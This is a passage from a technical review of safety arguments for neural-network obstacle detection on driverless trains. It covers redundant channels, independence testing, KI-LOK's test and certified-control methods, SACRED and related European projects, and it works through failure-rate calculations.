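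| Part of the system | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | Assumed | Misses 4% of obstacles |
| One module with two channels | 0.04² | Misses 0.16% |
| Three modules | 0.0016³ | Misses about 4 in a billion |
| Dangerous failures per hour | 2/24 × 0.0016³ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The result is almost 300 times better than the limit. For a single module, the paper gives a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but its inputs yield 2/24 × 0.0016, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This error does not affect the final figure.

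Gleirscher and colleagues used a Markov model to calculate the miss rate of a module. The model describes the module as a set of states, such as "camera has delivered an image" or "network has missed the obstacle", with a rate for each step from one state to the next. A program adds up the probabilities of all paths that end with an unreported obstacle. The miss rates of the two channels remain variables, so developers can insert measured values later.

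The model also includes faults in the sensors, the communication and the voter, which compares the channels, but these affect the result very little. The system's miss rate is therefore essentially 0.04⁶, and this figure depends almost entirely on whether all six channels miss obstacles independently.

### Testing a network by its own groups of images

The 4% is an assumed value. Gleirscher and colleagues also propose a way to test a trained network, starting from how the network groups images.

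The network turns each image into a number, where 1 means "obstacle". If you change a picture of a car on the track little by little, so that the car moves, shrinks or changes colour, and the output stays at 1 throughout, all the pictures along the way belong to one group. A picture of a cow belongs to a different group if every gradual change from the car picture to the cow picture passes through images that the network classifies as clear track. The developers would approximate the groups from the functions that connect the network's layers.

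The test then has four steps:

1. Testers draw random obstacle images from a large collection until every group has come up at least once.
2. They repeat this many times to estimate how common each group is and how many images a complete round takes.
3. They suppose that there is one more type of obstacle, which the network overlooks, and calculate how many images they would need to be almost certain of drawing it.
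4. If the longer test finds no such type, they conclude with the chosen confidence that the groups are complete.

This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone must buy to get every picture card in a series. If the groups have the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the average number of images is:

∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × … × (1 − e^(−pₙx))] dx

For ten equally common groups, the testers will need about 29 images on average to cover them all. If one group makes up only one obstacle in 1,000, they will need at least 1,000 images on average.

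Testers need 299 images without a miss to rule out, with 95% confidence, an overlooked type that makes up 1% of obstacles. A simple test of safe.trAIn's target needs the same number. For a type that makes up 0.01% of obstacles, they need about 30,000. The groups can help testers check whether a test covers what the network has learned, but they don't make rare obstacles any easier to find.

Calculating the groups would also be difficult for a large network. Gleirscher and colleagues advise developers to check first for pairs of nearly identical images where the network recognises only one. Ordinary image classifiers usually have many such pairs.

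A follow-up by Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), adds an upper confidence limit for the remaining error. They consider it essential that the tests account for the network's internal structure. They conclude that driverless freight trains are certifiable today if developers use UL 4600 and ISO 21448 alongside the railway standards.

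The freight-train design requires surprisingly little of each channel. Seventy-four independent encounters without a miss are enough to show that a channel misses at most 4% of obstacles. Showing that the channels do not fail together is more difficult.

### Testing whether two channels fail independently

Gleirscher and colleagues base their hardware argument on separation, since each channel has its own cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring. For the software, they propose testing whether the two channels rely on related pixels. Testers run both channels on the same images and use an explanation method to mark the pixels that were essential to each channel's decision. They then apply a chi-squared test, a standard check for a relationship between two sets of results. If the marked pixels are related, the developers retrain the network with other data or change its structure.

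A test that compares the pixels two detectors rely on could reject a good pair. Both detectors should rely on pixels where the person appears in the image, so their pixels are related even if their misses are not. The test could also accept a bad pair. One detector might rely on people's heads and the other on their legs, but both could miss a person in deep shadow.

Comparing the misses would be more direct. If each channel misses 40 of 1,000 obstacles, two independent channels would both miss 1.6 on average. Ten shared misses would be clear evidence that the channels are related, but three could easily occur by chance. Yet if the true rate of shared misses were 0.3% instead of 0.16%, three of these two-channel modules would all miss the same obstacle 6.6 times as often as the model predicts, even if the modules were independent.

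### What a real image classifier would do to the result

Some obstacles are harder to see than others, for every detector. Suppose that 90% of obstacles are easy and each channel misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each channel misses 31%. The average is still 4%. Even if the channels are independent within each group, the chance that all six miss an obstacle is:

0.9 × 0.01⁶ + 0.1 × 0.31⁶ ≈ 0.00009

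With two events a day, this gives 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, about 20,000 times the model's result and 74 times the permitted rate.

The model is just as sensitive to a situation that makes all six channels fail at once. If such a situation occurred in about one encounter in 800,000, it would use up the whole permitted rate. All six channels use cameras, so they could all fail to detect a person in black clothes on an unlit line.

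Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect dense fog or snow, because its images no longer contain recognisable shapes, and the train then stops. Light fog is more dangerous because the rails and nearest masts remain visible, so the images look usable even though a person 400 metres away has disappeared. Adding radar and lidar, which they suggest as a further improvement, would probably help more than adding cameras.

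The image collection is another weak point, because the test requires random, independent samples of the obstacles that trains meet, and railways have no such collection for rare obstacles. The paper also assumes that developing the software to SIL 4 leaves no dangerous programming faults.

Six channels would also produce more false alarms than one. If each channel independently gave a false alarm on 2% of kilometres, there would be at least one false alarm on 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11%, of kilometres, and the train would brake without reason about every nine kilometres.

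Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that under EN 50129, redundancy is a valid argument only against random hardware faults. They use UL 4600 partly because it allows developers to account for the systematic errors of a trained network. Even under UL 4600, the assessor would still need evidence that the redundant channels fail independently.

### KI-LOK's four-part method

KI-LOK, a German project that ran from April 2021 to September 2024, approached the problem through testing. Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024), in *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb*, summarise a method that Roßbach and colleagues published the same year. It has four parts:

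1. **Ontology:** The developers write a formal description of the operating conditions and add how likely each condition is.
2. **Test cases:** A 3D simulation generates varied scenes from this description, with different tracks, weather and objects.
3. **Evaluation:** The developers test the learned component alone and as part of the whole system, and search for inputs that make it fail.
4. **Monitoring:** Software checks safety-critical properties while the train is running.

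If the results are not good enough, the developers restrict the operating conditions or improve the component with more data. They end up with an estimate of how often the component will fail in service, which is valid only if the test data are representative.

Zeller and Schnitzer object that it is unclear whether the KI-LOK method produces a complete safety case. The objection is fair, because the method's four activities produce evidence without a rule for deciding when there is enough. The method also has no obvious place for some problems, such as a fault in the training software. But it does produce an expected failure rate, which safe.trAIn's list of concerns doesn't. Developers could use the list to look for reasons to distrust that rate.

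The probabilities in the first part address one of the assessors' main criticisms of safe.trAIn, that its tests might not be representative. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) develops the idea further by dividing the possible scenes into classes, treating each class as an abstract test case, and drawing the cases according to their probability in service. Conventional methods select combinations of conditions regardless of how rare each combination is.

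The difference can decide whether a detector that is weak at night passes, because its overall miss rate depends on the share of night scenes. The railway therefore has to know the share of night encounters fairly accurately. For rarer conditions, such as people lying on the track, it may have very little data.

### Checking the answer instead of the network

KI-LOK also tried to prove properties mathematically, as railways do for signalling software. Leuschel and colleagues concluded early on that this would not work for obstacle detection itself, because nobody can define a correctly detected obstacle in mathematical terms. They therefore modelled only the surrounding system, including the decision to brake. For simplified versions of the model, they proved that the train avoids dangerous situations if it has correctly recognised all signals, points and obstacles and the course of the track,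 but whether it recognises them correctly still has to be tested.

A second attempt was to measure, as some researchers do, what share of a network's neurons a set of tests activates, much as software testers count the lines of code they have run. According to *KI-LOK*, another account of the project, such measures were not effective. This is a reason for caution about the approach of Peleska and colleagues, although their groups of images use a network's structure differently.

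"Certified control", in which a simple conventional program accepts or rejects a neural network's answer, was more successful. The Düsseldorf team tried it on signs for shunting, the movement of vehicles within stations and yards. The checking program finds the outlines of the half-circles on a sign and measures their angle. With good enough images, it distinguished three kinds of sign in every test. In other cases it rejected correct detections because the sign was too small or off-centre, and it sometimes accepted incorrect ones.

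The team then connected a real network and the checking program to its formal model of the train. The resulting paper, *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), also describes a "safety shield" that stops the train if the network finds no signal at a position where the model includes one. The paper reports that without either measure, the network detected so many false stop signals that the train made no progress. The checking program removed most of these. Some dangerous cases remained in which the shield did not apply, and the train could still run past a signal that the network had missed.

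Neither measure transfers easily to obstacles. A simple program can check a stop sign because its shape is fixed, but landslides have no fixed shape, and Leuschel and colleagues see little prospect of extending the method to other classes of object. Like safe.trAIn's fusion monitors, the checking program cannot add a detection when the network misses a person. The shield can respond to missed signals, but only because a map shows where they are, and obstacles such as fallen trees cannot be mapped in advance.

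### SAFEXPLAIN and explanations during operation

SAFEXPLAIN, a European research project on deep learning in safety-critical systems, has a driverless train as one of its case studies. The Basque research centre Ikerlan develops this case study. The project's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes a system that detects people and obstacles on the track and in the doorways and estimates their positions.

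In the project's safety pattern, deep learning and conventional safety software perform the safety function together. Ikerlan tests the pattern with simulated inputs and outputs, which avoids buying expensive equipment but does not test the real sensors.

SAFEXPLAIN differs from safe.trAIn mainly in its use of explanations. safe.trAIn used explanation methods such as saliency maps during development, while SAFEXPLAIN also aims to use them to help diagnose faults while the train is running. For example, if the network reports a person but its decision depends mostly on pixels in the sky, the safety software could discount the report and rely on another channel. This is harder when the network misses a person, because there is no detection to explain. The 2023 description gives aims for the pattern but no miss rates.

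### SACRED and safety by context

safe.trAIn's target is an average over all encounters. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, warn that averages can hide rare situations in which a system consistently performs badly. Their method, SACRED, defines what is safe for each context. They developed it with support from Siemens Mobility for a proposed driverless light-rail system in Berlin, which was still hypothetical.

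The method has seven steps:

1. Turn the idea into a model of the railway and choose a critical situation to study.
2. Identify hazards, both physical ones and those in the computer's representation of the scene.
3. Check the hazards and the right responses with drivers and past incident reports.
4. Rank the hazards again in the light of what the drivers said, and return to step 2 if new ones have appeared.
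5. Plan how the system should respond to failures.
6. Compare the planned system with the technology available.
7. Write a "safe operating concept" with the limits within which the train may run.

At a deceleration of 0.8 m/s², a train leaving a station at 20 km/h can stop within about 20 metres, but a train travelling at 100 km/h needs about 480 metres. A detector with a range of 200 metres could therefore be adequate at the platform but not on the open line. Under SACRED, these would be two contexts with different requirements, whereas an overall recall figure would combine them.

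Hunter and colleagues start from what any train can meet on the line rather than what a particular system can handle. This makes it harder to leave difficult situations out of the analysis. The method is most useful before development begins, when a railway has to decide whether a driverless service is realistic. It doesn't specify how to show that a finished neural network meets the limits, and the 2024 paper leaves the details of each step to later work.

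In a small follow-up check, Hunter applied a detector based on the German dataset OSDaR23 to British images taken 400 metres from green signals, and it produced no valid detection. British drivers should be able to see a signal for four to eight seconds before passing it, which at 125 mph means 220 to 440 metres. The check concerned signals, not obstacles, and used data recorded for other purposes, so it doesn't show what a well-trained detector could do, but it does show that a general dataset can fail to meet the needs of a specific context.

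Hunter also tested the value of context in a simulator, using 25 runs on a route to Newcastle. The program predicted the driver's next use of power or brakes. When it gave more weight to the information that matters in each situation, such as the speed limit while cruising, its accuracy while cruising rose from 65–75% to about 80%. Accuracy reached about 90% when the program was also given the previous input. These results support the idea that context matters for driving, but they don't concern obstacle detection.

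### European programmes and trials

Rail projects can share an architecture even if they disagree on the safety argument. R2DATO accepted safe.trAIn's five-function architecture as a reference. Since December 2022, R2DATO has aimed to develop and demonstrate train operation up to full autonomy. One of its tasks, according to its *D5.3* (2024), is to collect the results of earlier projects. These presumably include TAURO, a European predecessor that worked on technologies for autonomous trains.

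A common architecture mainly helps with interfaces. In its overview, safe.trAIn adds perception, an incident prevention module, a digital map and remote control to the equipment of a GoA2 train. If all suppliers agree on what passes between these parts, a railway can buy the detector from one company and the brake control from another. The architecture doesn't determine how many obstacles a detector misses, so each new detector needs its own evidence.

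AutomatedTrain, the German follow-up project, focuses on obtaining this evidence at a reasonable cost. Spenneberg et al. (2024) describe several test environments for a GoA4 system, which should reduce the number of slow and expensive field tests. The work continues safe.trAIn's virtual test field and has the same potential weakness, that results from simulation may not hold on a real line.

Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company, DB InfraGO, has also worked on what happens after obstacle detection misses something. A driver who hits an object usually hears or feels it, but a train without staff needs sensors to detect the impact. In *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment*, Herrmann, Chenkov and colleagues (2026) tested three methods for detecting that a wheel has run over an object. A neural network was right in 99.6% of cases on average, compared with 85% and 88.6% for the two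 conventional methods.

Such a sensor can't prevent the collision, but it could make the train stop and call for help. It could also reveal some of the obstacles that the detector missed, which a driverless train otherwise can't count directly. People who jumped aside in time would still not be counted. The 99.6% may also be less impressive in service than it sounds. If the network judged one second of travel at a time and all its errors were false alarms, it would raise about 14 false alarms an hour.

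### Assisting a driver and replacing one

Trains reported to "detect obstacles with AI" use systems with very different responsibilities. One of KI-LOK's two case studies was a driver assistance system. The table compares it with several trials and services.

| System | What it does | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|
| KI-LOK case study | Detects objects in the train's path | A driver runs the train |
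| Trials by the French railway SNCF | Test perception and automatic driving, at up to 25 km/h | A driver supervises |
| EDITA in Czechia | Drives and stops for obstacles | A driver is in the cab, as the law requires |
| JR Kyushu's Kashii Line | Drives automatically | An attendant in the cab watches for obstacles |
| Rio Tinto's freight trains | Run without a crew on a network of 1,500 km | Nobody on board |

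Rio Tinto's trains, the most advanced in the table, run on the mining company's own heavy-freight network in Western Australia. Haxthausen and colleagues write that the trains have run unmanned since 2019 and that the remaining challenge is to achieve the same on crowded lines through towns and countryside. The service shows that long freight trains can run without a crew, but it is weak evidence that a system can detect people on a European regional line.

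An assistance system only has to find some of the obstacles that the driver misses. Suppose a driver misses 1% of obstacles and the system misses 20%, independently of the driver. Together they miss 0.2%, so even a mediocre detector makes the train much safer. Without the driver, the same detector would miss 20%, which is 20 times safe.trAIn's limit.

Assistance can also make drivers less attentive. If the driver in this example came to rely on the system and missed 6% of obstacles, the two together would miss 1.2%, more than the driver used to miss alone. The safety case for an assistance system therefore has to cover how drivers behave when they use it. Its approval would not show that the detector could do the job alone.
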